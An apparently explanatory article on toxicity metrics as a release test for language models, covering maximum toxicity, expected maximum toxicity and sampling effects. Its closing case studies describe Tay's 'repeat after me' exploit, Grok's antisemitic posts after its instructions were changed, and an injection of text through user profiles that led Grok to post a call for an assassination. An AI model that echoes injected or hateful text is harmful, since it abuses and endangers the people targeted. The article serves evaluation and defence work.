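# Maximum toxicity over adversarial prompts as a test for releasing a language model

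## How the test works and how its scores are computed

A language model is a program that takes in some text, called the prompt, and continues it. Its output can include insults, threats and slurs, so a developer may want to know how abusive it can get before releasing the model. One way to find out is to give the model prompts meant to provoke abuse. A second program rates each output for abusiveness on a scale from 0 to 1, and the testers take the highest rating as the model's score. If the score is above a limit fixed in advance, the developer does not release the model.

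Researchers call abusive text "toxic", and a model's maximum toxicity is the highest toxicity rating that any of its outputs receives. The choice of prompts, number of outputs, rating program and limit can each change the test's result. Maximum toxicity can be confused with expected maximum toxicity, the best-known published measure with "maximum" in its name, which is an average and can rank two models in the opposite order.

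### From prompts to a decision

The test starts with a set of adversarial prompts, which are inputs written or selected to provoke a harmful output. An adversarial prompt might be the first half of an insult, a question that takes a slur for granted, or a request for abuse presented as dialogue for a play. Testers can write these prompts by hand, select them from existing text, or use a program to search for them. In *ToxSearch* (2025), for example, one language model mutates and recombines prompts to find those that draw the most toxic response from another.

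The model then answers each prompt several times, and each output is called a sample. Samples differ because the model picks each token (a word or a piece of one) by a weighted random draw, so the same prompt can give a harmless output on one run and a toxic one on the next. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and higher temperatures make unlikely tokens more likely to be picked. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 limits the draw to the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. These settings affect how often rare outputs appear, and the maximum depends on rare outputs, so the write-up of the test should include the settings along with the number of samples and their length.

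Next, a scorer (an automatic classifier or another language model acting as judge) gives each sample a toxicity score from 0 to 1, with higher scores for text it judges more likely to be abusive. Researchers usually use Perspective API, a free service from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) calls it the de facto standard for measuring toxicity, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as its last day of service.

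Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and would probably make someone leave the conversation. This standard is meant for comment sections and concerns manners more than consequences. The score could therefore be low for polite instructions on poisoning a neighbour and high for a friendly message full of swearing. The service also returns separate scores for insult, threat, profanity, identity attack and a few other attributes, but the measures below all use the toxicity score.

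Researchers disagree about how to interpret a score such as 0.8. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), which introduced expected maximum toxicity, reads the score as the probability that a text is toxic, because Jigsaw had adjusted the classifier's outputs to behave like probabilities. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw made this adjustment on a half-toxic dataset, a mix that no real body of text resembles. It is safer to use the scores to rank texts from less to more suspect than to conclude from a score of 0.8 that eight in ten such texts are abusive.

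Scorers make two kinds of error: they rate some acceptable texts as toxic (false positives) and some harmful texts as acceptable (false negatives). According to the project page for the Allen Institute for AI's 2020 study, *Real Toxicity Prompts*, automatic methods often miss subtle offensiveness, and they also flag harmless text about sensitive topics or by members of minority groups. In a filter on a live product, a false positive causes a false block, where an acceptable output never reaches the user. In a release test, it can cause a false hold, where the developer keeps back a model because of an acceptable output. In both settings, a false negative means that a harmful output goes undetected.

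The testers then reduce the scores to one summary number and compare it with a threshold, the score above which an output counts as toxic. Research papers mostly use 0.5. The release criterion is the rule that turns this comparison into a decision, for example "release the model if its maximum toxicity is at most 0.5". Testers need to write down the criterion before they run the test, because a team that chooses its threshold after seeing the scores can nearly always find one that the model passes.

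### The four summary numbers

Suppose a test has $N$ prompts and $k$ samples per prompt, and write $s_{ij}$ for the toxicity score of sample $j$ from prompt $i$. The plainest summary is average toxicity, the mean of all the scores:

$$\text{average toxicity}=\frac{1}{Nk}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{k}s_{ij}$$

Expected maximum toxicity takes the highest score among each prompt's samples and then averages those highest scores over the prompts:

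$$\text{expected maximum toxicity}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}s_{ij}$$

Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the $k$ samples scores above the threshold $t$. The bracket in the formula equals 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 when it does not:

$$\text{toxicity probability}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\max_{j}s_{ij}>t\right]$$

Maximum toxicity drops the averaging altogether and takes the highest score anywhere in the test:

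$$\text{maximum toxicity}=\max_{i}\,\max_{j}\,s_{ij}$$

Toxicity probability is one kind of exceedance rate, which is the share of outputs or of prompts above the threshold. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) call the version that counts single outputs the toxic fraction.

A toy test with three prompts and four samples each shows the arithmetic. The scores are invented.

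| | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 | Sample 4 | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.62 |
| Prompt 3 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

The twelve scores add up to 1.80, so average toxicity is 0.15. The highest scores for each of the three prompts add up to 1.10, so expected maximum toxicity is about 0.37. With a threshold of 0.5, one of the three prompts has a toxic sample, so the toxicity probability is 0.33. Only one of the twelve outputs is toxic, which makes the toxic fraction 0.08. Maximum toxicity is the highest single score, 0.62. Average toxicity can never exceed expected maximum toxicity, which can never exceed maximum toxicity, so the same model looks better or worse depending on which of these numbers a developer reports.

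A criterion on the maximum amounts to a ban on single outputs. If the highest of the twelve scores is no more than 0.5, then none of the twelve is above 0.5, and if none is above 0.5, then neither is the highest:

$$\max_{i,j}s_{ij}\le t\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad s_{ij}\le t\ \text{ for every } i \text{ and } j$$

"Maximum below the threshold", "no output above the threshold" and "toxicity probability of exactly zero" all describe the same rule. Once the highest score crosses the threshold, its size makes no difference. A model whose worst output scores 0.51 and a model whose worst output scores 0.99 would both be withheld from release, so the testers use the scorer only to get a yes-or-no result.

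The wordings can differ only when a score falls exactly on the threshold, so a careful criterion states whether that score counts as toxic. Pozzobon and colleagues noticed that the 2020 paper counts an output as toxic at 0.5 or more, whereas the code released with it requires more than 0.5.

### Two models in opposite order

Two invented models illustrate the difference between expected maximum toxicity and maximum toxicity. Testers run both on the same ten adversarial prompts and keep only the highest score among each model's samples for each prompt. Model A's highest score is 0.05 on each of nine prompts and 0.92 on the tenth. Model B's highest score is 0.30 on every prompt.

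For model A, expected maximum toxicity is (9 × 0.05 + 0.92) / 10 = 0.137. For model B it is 0.30.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected maximum toxicity | 0.137 | 0.30 |
| Toxicity probability (threshold 0.5) | 0.10 | 0 |
| Maximum toxicity | 0.92 | 0.30 |

Model A is safer by expected maximum toxicity, with less than half of B's score, but B is much safer by maximum toxicity. A developer who requires a maximum toxicity of at most 0.5 would release B and hold A. The same developer would release A and hold B if the criterion were an expected maximum toxicity of at most 0.2.

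The reason is that the two formulas weight the tenth prompt differently. Expected maximum toxicity is the mean, across prompts, of the highest score among each prompt's samples, so the 0.92 has a weight of one tenth. In a larger test it would have less. If A had 999 prompts at 0.05 and one at 0.92, its expected maximum toxicity would be about 0.051, while its maximum toxicity would still be 0.92.

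Descriptions of the measure often leave out the averaging. The Allen Institute for AI's project page presents it as a risk score for the "worst-case scenario", and Pozzobon and colleagues write that it captures the worst case. *Aya Model* (Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a language model for 101 languages, is more exact and reports the average toxicity of the "worst-case" outputs.

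*Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu, 2026) describes expected maximum toxicity as the highest score a model could reach on a dataset, and toxicity probability as the average score across outputs. These descriptions can't both be right, because the paper reports an expected maximum toxicity of 0.86 and a toxicity probability of 99.5% for Mistral 7B on toxic prompts, and an average can't exceed the maximum. The two figures are consistent under the standard definitions. Readers should check whether a "maximum" in a paper or a model's documentation is an average over prompts before treating it as a worst case.

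### Where the measure comes from

Expected maximum toxicity comes from a 2020 study by Gehman and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. They wanted to know how often language models produce toxic text when used for something like autocomplete, where the user types half a sentence and the model finishes it.

The researchers took their prompts from OpenWebText, a large collection of English web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They split the pages into sentences, scored each sentence with Perspective API, and took 25,000 sentences from each of four equal ranges of the 0-to-1 toxicity scale. Toxic sentences are rare online, so a random sample would have contained few of them. The researchers then cut each of the 100,000 sentences in half and used the first half, about twelve tokens long on average, as the prompt. When they scored the prompts on their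 own, roughly 22,000 were toxic by the 0.5 standard and 77,000 were not.

Each model continued each prompt 25 times, with at most 20 tokens per continuation, a temperature of 1 and nucleus sampling at p = 0.9. That comes to about 2.5 million outputs per model. The study covered OpenAI's GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3, and CTRL, a model that takes a code for the kind of text the user wants. The researchers ran CTRL with its web text code and again with its Wikipedia code, and listed the Wikipedia version as CTRL-WIKI.

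| Model | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| GPT-3 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| CTRL | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| CTRL-WIKI | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.44 |

The columns for non-toxic prompts understandably attracted the most attention. GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries for 48% of these innocuous half-sentences. The standard deviation of the prompts' highest scores was around 0.2 for every model, so a mean near 0.5 covers many prompts whose highest score was low and many whose highest score was very high.

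The table does not report maximum toxicity, but another finding of the study gives a lower bound. On 1,225 of the prompts, each of the five models produced at least one output that scored 0.9 or higher. Each model's maximum toxicity was therefore between 0.9 and 1, and a release criterion with any threshold below 0.9 would have held back all five. Because the maxima were so close together, researchers could have learned almost nothing from them about which model was worse. An average over prompts is more informative for comparing models, which may be part of why the field settled on it. A release decision, however, requires comparing one model with a threshold, not with other models.

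Later models score much lower on similar prompts. Üstün and colleagues translated 10,000 non-toxic prompts from the same dataset into other languages and drew 25 samples for each prompt. Averaged over 14 languages, their Aya model had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.22 and a toxicity probability of 8%. Part of the drop may come from the scorer, because Jigsaw retrained Perspective API in the meantime.

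The prompts in this dataset are ordinary web text, not attacks. Gehman and colleagues contrast these "naturally occurring" prompts with earlier work on adversarial triggers, nonsense strings that researchers had constructed to set off toxic output in GPT-2. A fifth of the prompts are toxic, and some of the innocuous ones also led to toxic output, such as those that end on an opening quotation mark or a phrase like "full of". Passing on these prompts shows how a model handles unfinished sentences that happen to invite toxic text, which is weaker evidence than passing on prompts from people who were trying to break it. A developer who uses the measure for a release test has to supply the adversarial prompts separately.

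The same study also tested the models without prompts, which shows more directly how the maximum depends on the number of outputs. The researchers had each model generate 10,000 short texts from only a start signal and scored them. They then drew $n$ texts at random from this pool, recorded the highest score, put the texts back, and repeated the draw 1,000 times. The average of these 1,000 highest scores is their estimate of expected maximum toxicity for $n$ outputs. "Expected" here refers to an average over repeated draws, whereas elsewhere in the paper it refers to an average over prompts. The estimate rises with $n$. All five models passed 0.5 within 100 outputs, and most passed 0.9 by 1,000. GPT-2's estimate was 0.44 for 25 outputs and 0.65 for 100.

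### Why 5, 10 and 25 samples give different answers

An extra sample can raise the highest toxicity score so far but never lower it, so expected maximum toxicity, toxicity probability and maximum toxicity all tend to rise as testers draw more samples. If GPT-2 scores higher on these metrics after 100 outputs than after 25, the model itself has not become more toxic. More samples make average toxicity and toxic fraction steadier without tending to raise or lower them.

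The toy test above shows what this does to a decision. Suppose the testers had stopped after two samples per prompt. The highest scores would have been 0.10, 0.20 and 0.07, expected maximum toxicity would have come out at 0.12 where four samples gave 0.37, and maximum toxicity would have been 0.20. At a threshold of 0.5 the model passes with two samples and fails with four. (How fast a maximum climbs, and what a pass is worth after a given number of tries, is a question of probability theory that comes up below.)

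Published studies differ widely in how many samples they draw per prompt. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Surana, Rathod and Satishkumar, 2026) drew one sample per prompt from the small version of GPT-2 and found that 4.2% of outputs from non-toxic prompts scored 0.5 or higher. With one sample per prompt, toxicity probability and toxic fraction are the same number. Gehman and colleagues drew 25 samples per prompt from the same model and reported 48%, more than ten times as high. Most of the gap probably comes from the number of samples, though the newer study also used a different subset of prompts and a later version of the scorer.

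HELM, a Stanford University benchmark that runs many models on the same tasks, includes these prompts but draws five samples for each. Pozzobon and colleagues conclude that its toxicity results are not comparable with those of research that followed the original procedure. They add that with HELM's default settings, some models are likely to return the same continuation five times, which leaves only one distinct sample. Stanford AIMS's data page *RealToxicityPrompts* includes a similar warning next to the HELM scores.

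Sample counts can also differ within a single table. Gehman and colleagues tested several ways of making GPT-2 less toxic, including further training on non-toxic text and PPLM, a method that steers the model away from toxic words as it writes. PPLM took 14 seconds per output and plain GPT-2 took 0.2, so they drew only 10 samples per prompt for PPLM and 25 for everything else. In the table's caption, they mention that PPLM had fewer prompts but give 25 as the sample count for every method. On non-toxic prompts, PPLM has the lowest toxicity probability in the table, 0.17, compared with 0.23 for further training.

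PPLM's toxicity probability is 0.17 over 10 samples. If samples are independent and every prompt is equally risky, it would rise to 1 − 0.83^2.5, or about 0.37, over 25 samples. It would rise by less if a minority of prompts accounts for most of the risk, which is more realistic. PPLM's probability over 25 samples is therefore roughly between 0.17 and 0.37. Its rival's 0.23 falls within that range, so whether PPLM would keep its lead with 25 samples cannot be determined from the published numbers.

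At the high end, Üstün and colleagues used 800 samples per prompt in a separate test with 28 prompts about identity groups, such as genders and religions. They found much higher toxicity probabilities than in their 25-sample test, and they note that drawing more samples makes a toxic output substantially more likely to appear. They also reported 25-sample results for the identity prompts to allow a fairer comparison.

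Testers who kept every individual score can compare a 25-sample test with a five-sample test without generating new outputs. They draw random groups of five from a prompt's 25 scores and average the highest score in each group, which estimates the expected maximum from a five-sample test on that prompt. Gehman and colleagues used the same kind of repeated draw to build their unprompted curve. The method can't convert a five-sample result into a 25-sample one, because the other 20 scores are missing. The maximum toxicity across all prompts rises with the number of prompts as well as the number of samples. If a release criterion sets a threshold without fixing both numbers, a developer can help a model pass by using fewer prompts or samples.

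## Why the worst score decides rather than the average

If a release depends on maximum toxicity, one abusive output can block the release of a model that answered thousands of other prompts politely. The four main arguments for such a strict rule are that testers can dilute an average with harmless prompts, that hostile users choose the prompts that produce abuse, that rare failures happen often at scale, and that politeness to one person does not make up for abuse of another. Each argument depends on assumptions about users or harm, and the argument from scale supports averages at least as much as maxima. Average toxicity and expected maximum toxicity are both averages over prompts, so most points about averages apply to both.

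### Diluting an average with harmless prompts

Model A from the earlier example has an expected maximum toxicity of 0.137, because its highest score is 0.05 on nine prompts and 0.92 on the tenth. Suppose the testers add 90 harmless prompts, such as requests for recipes, and A's highest score on each of them is 0.02. The new average is

$$\frac{10\times 0.137+90\times 0.02}{100}\approx 0.032$$

The model hasn't changed and still produces the same abusive output for the same prompt, but its average score is less than a quarter of what it was. Its maximum toxicity is still 0.92.

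A developer who wants to pass may need far fewer than 90 extra prompts. If the criterion is an expected maximum toxicity of at most 0.10, model A fails on the original ten prompts and passes once the testers add five harmless ones, which bring the average to 0.098. In general, a test with $N$ prompts and an average of $a$ gets down to a threshold $t$ when the testers add at least

$$m=\frac{N(a-t)}{t-h}$$

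prompts with a score of $h$ each, where $h$ is below $t$. Enough harmless prompts can therefore get any model past any threshold above $h$.

A team that adds more everyday topics to its test will probably lower its model's average toxicity score, even if it has no intent to cheat. In Gehman and colleagues' study, GPT-2's expected maximum toxicity was 0.75 on toxic prompts and 0.51 on non-toxic ones. The average would be 0.63 with equal numbers of each, but about 0.56 over the whole dataset, where most prompts are non-toxic.

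Testers can avoid most dilution by fixing the prompts in advance or by reporting adversarial prompts separately from ordinary ones. Dilution is therefore a better argument for controlling the prompt set than for giving up averages. The maximum is still easier to police, because extra prompts can never lower it. An outside body could require at least 1,000 specified adversarial prompts and let the developer add others. With an average, it would also have to control the added prompts.

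If nine in ten real requests are harmless, the diluted figure of 0.032 describes what ordinary users get better than 0.137 does.

### Hostile users choose their prompts

An average over $N$ prompts gives each prompt a weight of $1/N$, which would suit a user who picked prompts at random from the testers' list. But someone who wants abusive text tries prompts until one works, and then keeps using it. Model A's nine harmless prompts offer no protection against this user, who will get the output that scores 0.92. Model B's highest score was 0.30 on every prompt, so the same user would get 0.30 at worst.

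Hostile users also don't have to find the prompt themselves. Once one person posts it online, others can copy it, so a prompt that made up a thousandth of the test can become a large part of the abusive traffic.

However, hostile users can try prompts that the testers didn't. The maximum over the test prompts is only a lower bound on the highest toxicity score they could elicit, and a determined user might find a prompt that leads model B to produce text scoring 0.99.

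The argument also depends on how easily users can retry. Suppose model A's worst prompt gives the abusive output in one of 25 samples. A user who sends the prompt once has a 4% chance of getting abuse, while a user who sends it 50 times has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.96^50). Taking the highest score over samples makes sense for a free chatbot with unlimited retries, but less sense for a service that suspends accounts after a few hostile requests.

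The harm also depends on who sees the output. Someone who coaxes an insult out of a chatbot in private has received what they asked for, but they can do more damage if the chatbot replies in public, where the insult can reach the person or group it is about.

### Rare outputs at scale

If a model produces an abusive output once in a million queries and receives a million queries a day, it will produce about one a day. The chance of at least one on a given day is

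$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.63$$

and the chance of at least one in a week is 99.9%. At a hundred million queries a day, the same model would produce about a hundred abusive outputs daily.

This calculation is a good reason to worry about rare failures, because a tiny average can correspond to a large number of abusive outputs. But it multiplies a frequency by a volume, as someone who prefers averages would, so it does not show that a single output should decide the release.

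A test of 10,000 outputs also has only about a 1% chance of finding a one-in-a-million failure, so the maximum would nearly always miss it. Adversarial prompts help only if they make the failure much more common than it is in ordinary use.

With unlimited samples, testers would have the opposite problem, because nearly every model would have a maximum toxicity close to 1. Plain sampling from a language model gives every token at least a small probability, so almost any text will appear eventually. *ToViLaG* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2023), a study of models that generate captions for images or images from captions, points out that toxicity probability approaches 1 as the number of samples per prompt grows. Good and bad models would then differ only in how often they produce toxic outputs.

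### Whether polite outputs make up for abusive ones

Suppose a chatbot answers 999 people politely and sends a slur to the thousandth. The average toxicity is low, but the polite answers do nothing for the person who received the slur. This moral argument applies even if no user is hostile.

Toxicity scores never go below zero, so a polite output can't cancel an abusive one in an average. It lowers the average only by adding to the number of outputs that the total is divided by. A developer who accepts the moral argument could therefore limit the total number of abusive outputs, which polite outputs can't reduce, without using the maximum.

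A more serious problem with the average is that small scores add up. Forty-six outputs at 0.02 contribute as much to it as one output at 0.92, although a recipe that scores 0.02 does not insult its reader at all. Model B has a worse average than model A for the same reason, even though readers might not call any of B's outputs abusive. The exceedance rate avoids this problem because it counts only outputs above the threshold.

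The moral argument also raises a problem for the maximum. If the abuse of one person matters however well others fare, so does the abuse of a second, but maximum toxicity is the same whether a model abuses one person or ten thousand.

### The case for the average

The best argument for an average is that the harm a model does depends on how often it fails, how bad the failures are and how many people use it:

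$$\text{expected harm}=\text{frequency}\times\text{severity}\times\text{volume}$$

Maximum toxicity does not measure how often a model fails. In another invented example, model C gives an output that scores 0.95 once in a million queries, model D gives one that scores 0.90 once in ten, and all their other outputs score 0. At a million queries a day, C produces about one abusive output and D 100,000. D still has the lower maximum toxicity, provided the test is large enough to find C's failure. With a threshold of 0.5, the developer would hold back both models and treat them as equally unfit for release.

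Judging a model by its worst score gives developers poor incentives. A team that cuts its model's failures from one in ten to one in ten thousand has made them a thousand times rarer for ordinary users, but it gets no credit if the test still finds one failure.

Wang and colleagues similarly object that expected maximum toxicity and toxicity probability don't reflect what share of a prompt's samples are toxic. A prompt with one toxic sample out of ten counts as much towards toxicity probability as a prompt with ten out of ten. Their alternative, WInToRe, takes the share of inputs above a toxicity threshold, subtracts the share of outputs above it, and averages the difference over a series of thresholds. With many evenly spaced thresholds between 0 and 1, the average share of scores above the threshold approaches the mean score. In practice, WInToRe is therefore roughly a difference between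 averages, the mean toxicity of the inputs minus that of the outputs.

Testers can also estimate an average more precisely than a maximum. The average's standard error, the typical size of its random error, is $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores and $N$ is the number of prompts. With the standard deviation of around 0.2 from Gehman and colleagues' study, 1,000 prompts give a standard error of about 0.006. Repeating the test with 1,000 new prompts of the same kind would rarely change the average by more than 0.02.

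The maximum can vary widely from one run to the next. Suppose a model gives one abusive output per 1,000 on average, and a test draws 1,000 outputs. The test will find at least one abusive output about 63% of the time. Two runs would lead to different release decisions in roughly 46% of cases. A developer who ran the test three times would get at least one pass about 75% of the time, so the release criterion has to state that every run counts. One wrong rating from the scorer can also set the maximum, but it barely changes the average.

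### Do the two kinds of score rank real models differently?

The invented models were designed to make the average and the worst score disagree, which real models may not do. In *PolygloToxicityPrompts*, Jain, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tested 62 language models on web text in 17 languages and computed both average toxicity and expected maximum toxicity. They used 5,000 prompts per language, drew ten samples per prompt at temperature 0.7, and scored the outputs with Perspective API. The models are several generations old, but the relation between the two measures is still informative.

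In the main text, Jain and colleagues report only average toxicity because they found similar trends for all the measures. This holds for large differences. Llama-2-13b-chat, a chatbot model from Meta, has the lowest value on both measures, and models without any training to follow instructions do badly on both. When two models have similar averages, however, the order often changes. The full results in the appendix include these three pairs:

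| Model | Average toxicity | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.197 | 0.320 | 26.4% |
| Aya101 | 0.179 | 0.377 | 34.0% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 0.093 | 0.157 | 0.7% |
| Tulu-2-7b | 0.087 | 0.232 | 12.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 0.194 | 0.290 | 23.6% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 0.184 | 0.370 | 34.4% |

In each pair, the model with the lower average toxicity has the higher expected maximum toxicity. The figures for GPT-3.5-Turbo and Aya101 cover all the languages with a lot of available text, and the other four rows cover German, English, Spanish and French.

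Tulu has a slightly lower average toxicity than Llama, but it gave at least one toxic output for 12% of the prompts, about 17 times Llama's share. A developer who chose between them by average toxicity would choose Tulu. The difference in averages is only 0.006, but with around 20,000 prompts per model it is about eight times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

The two Mistral models are successive versions, so comparing them is close to what a developer does before a release. The newer version has worse average toxicity but better expected maximum toxicity, so the choice of measure would determine whether the update counted as an improvement.

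The ranking of GPT-3.5-Turbo and Aya101 also reverses in the two groups of languages with less available text, where GPT-3.5-Turbo has the higher average toxicity but the lower expected maximum. The averages differ by only 0.004, which could be noise, while the expected maxima differ by 0.05 to 0.07. GPT-3.5-Turbo's higher average and lower toxicity probability suggest that it was toxic on fewer prompts but more consistently toxic on those.

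Wang and colleagues' results for image captions include a similar reversal. A captioning model called CLIP-ViL produced a toxic caption for 0.74% of the test images and another, OFA, for 3.41%, but OFA scores as slightly less toxic on WInToRe.

These comparisons address only part of the question, because Jain and colleagues do not report each model's highest score. That score was probably close to 1 for most models, given 50,000 outputs per model in each language.

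### Minimax and expected loss

Decision theory has names for the two positions. Someone who minimises expected loss chooses the option with the lowest average harm, weighted by how likely each situation is. Someone who follows the minimax rule chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Write $L(x)$ for the harm a model does when it receives prompt $x$, and $q(x)$ for the share of users' prompts that are $x$:

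$$\text{expected loss}=\sum_x q(x)\,L(x)\qquad\qquad\text{worst-case loss}=\max_x L(x)$$

An opponent who chose $q$ to do the most damage would put all the weight on the worst prompt, so the expected loss would equal the worst-case loss. Much of the disagreement over which loss to use is therefore about who controls the prompts.

In reality some users are hostile and most are not. If a share $\varepsilon$ of queries comes from hostile users who know the worst prompt, and the rest follow the testers' mix, then

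$$\text{expected loss}=(1-\varepsilon)\times\text{average}+\varepsilon\times\text{maximum}$$

If we treat each prompt's highest score as the harm it does, model A has an average of 0.137 and a maximum of 0.92 on the original ten prompts, while model B has 0.30 for both. Model A does less harm as long as fewer than about 21% of queries are hostile, which would be true of almost any product.

The result changes once the ordinary queries are realistic. Suppose both models also get the 90 harmless prompts and score 0.02 on each, so that A's average is 0.032 and B's is 0.048. Model B is now safer if hostile users send more than about 2.6% of the queries. Both models do so little harm on everyday requests that a small share of hostile queries accounts for most of the total harm. Including the harmless prompts therefore lowers A's average but also makes the average less relevant to the decision.

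Expected loss is the right standard if the developer knows roughly what users will send, users will not change their prompts to exploit the model, and harms to different people can be added together. A tool that summarises invoices for a company's own staff nearly meets these conditions. Minimax is right if users search for weaknesses and share them, and if a single output can cause most of the harm, such as a threat against a named person that millions of people see. A chatbot that posts publicly on a social network comes closest to this case. Many products fall between the two, and intermediate measures exist for them, such as conditional value at risk, which is the average score within a stated worst share of outputs, such as the worst 1%.

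Neither formula includes the benefits lost when a model isn't released. A model that refuses every request would have a very low maximum toxicity but would be useless, so a developer who relies on the maximum needs a separate check that the model still answers ordinary questions.

### Tay and Grok

Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter on March 23, 2016, and apologised for it two days later (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). According to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, Tay began repeating racially charged messages within hours and eventually generated its own. A Microsoft spokesperson blamed a coordinated effort by some users. One of their methods was to tweet "repeat after me" at Tay with a message, which it would then post (Johns Hopkins News-Letter, 2016).

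A test that included the prompt "repeat after me" followed by a slur would almost certainly have caught Tay's toxic output on the first sample. That output would have brought maximum toxicity close to 1 but raised the average over 1,000 prompts by only about 0.001. Tay's users looked for a prompt that worked and used it together, as the minimax argument assumes.

But the testers would have had to think of the prompt first. In Microsoft's apology, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Peter Lee, the head of its research arm, wrote that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this attack. Tay could well have passed a test built from the attacks Microsoft had prepared for, on its maximum score as well as its average. If the abuse Tay generated on its own depended on earlier conversations, single prompts would have missed that too, and testers would have needed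 long hostile exchanges.

Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, failed for a different reason. On July 8, 2025, it praised Hitler, posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". Tufekci (2025), in *'Garbage in, garbage out' behind AI's Nazi meltdown*, traces one such exchange to a fake account that had cheered the deaths of children in the Texas floods. Grok commented on the account's Jewish surname, and when a user asked who could best deal with the problem, it named Hitler.

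xAI published an explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. On the evening of July 7, an update had added outdated instructions to the system around Grok, and they stayed active for 16 hours. The company blamed three lines in particular. They told Grok to be unafraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. As a result, Grok followed the tone of hateful threads when it should have refused. Tufekci instead points to an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, as long as they were well substantiated. In both accounts the cause is a change in Grok's instructions, and KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes xAI's statement that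 the cause was independent of the underlying language model.

Testing the language model alone before its release would therefore have missed the problem, however the testers summarised the scores. They would have had to test the whole system, including its instructions, with prompts that placed Grok in the middle of a hateful thread, and repeat the test after every change. That test would probably have worked, because xAI later found the three lines by experimenting with the instructions.

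It is less clear that the testers would have needed the maximum score to catch the failure. In *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), published by Senator Hickenlooper's office, fourteen senators and two members of the House wrote that Grok had repeated one antisemitic trope more than 100 times in an hour. A failure that frequent would probably also have raised the average score on hateful threads, but in a broader test, thousands of ordinary questions could still have kept the average low. The legislators also asked xAI what tests it completed before updating Grok and whether those tests had shown any sign of antisemitism.

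In March 2026, X users began asking Grok for "vulgar" comments about religions and football clubs. Mint's *Elon Musk's X probes 'racist, hate-filled' content generated by Grok AI chatbot*, drawing on Sky News reporting, describes profanity-filled posts about Islam and Hinduism and a post that falsely blamed Liverpool fans for the Hillsborough disaster, in which 97 people died. The requests were simple, and some users just told Grok not to "hold back", according to Goal's *'Sickening'*. X removed the posts that Sky News flagged.

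A test over adversarial prompts would have caught this case more easily than the others, since a request for vulgar comments about a religion is an obvious prompt to include. DIGIT adds that Sky News had seen other vulgar requests go unanswered. The maximum suits such uneven behaviour better than the average, which the refusals would have lowered. The Hillsborough post is a harder case because a scorer would detect its insults, but the same false accusation in polite language could have passed.

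Five months later, users found that they could make Grok post whatever they liked by writing it in their profiles and asking Grok to repeat it. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Rants* (2026) reports that the resulting posts included a baseless accusation against Musk and a call for his assassination. The method adds one step to the "repeat after me" attack used on Tay in 2016. A tester who had copied the Tay prompt might still have missed it, because the abusive text was in the profile and the prompt looked harmless.

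## What a pass on a limited set of prompts shows

The highest toxicity score tends to rise with the number of outputs, as it did in Gehman and colleagues' unprompted test. A pass therefore means little unless the reader knows how many outputs the testers scored. With that number and a few assumptions, the reader can calculate how often the model could still be failing.

### The probability of a clean result

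Suppose each output has the same probability $p$ of scoring above the threshold, and the outputs are independent, so that one output's score does not make a high score on the next any more or less likely. Each output then stays within the threshold with probability $1-p$. All $n$ outputs in the test do so with probability

$$P(\text{clean result})=(1-p)^n$$

This is also the probability that maximum toxicity is at or below the threshold. It shrinks with every extra output unless $p$ is zero.

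| True failure rate | Clean result on 300 outputs | On 3,000 outputs | On 30,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | 74% | 5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.7% | 97% | 74% |

A model that fails once per 1,000 outputs would pass a 300-output test about three times in four, but a 3,000-output test only one time in twenty. (The same formula applies to a scorer's false alarms, which also accumulate as a test grows.)

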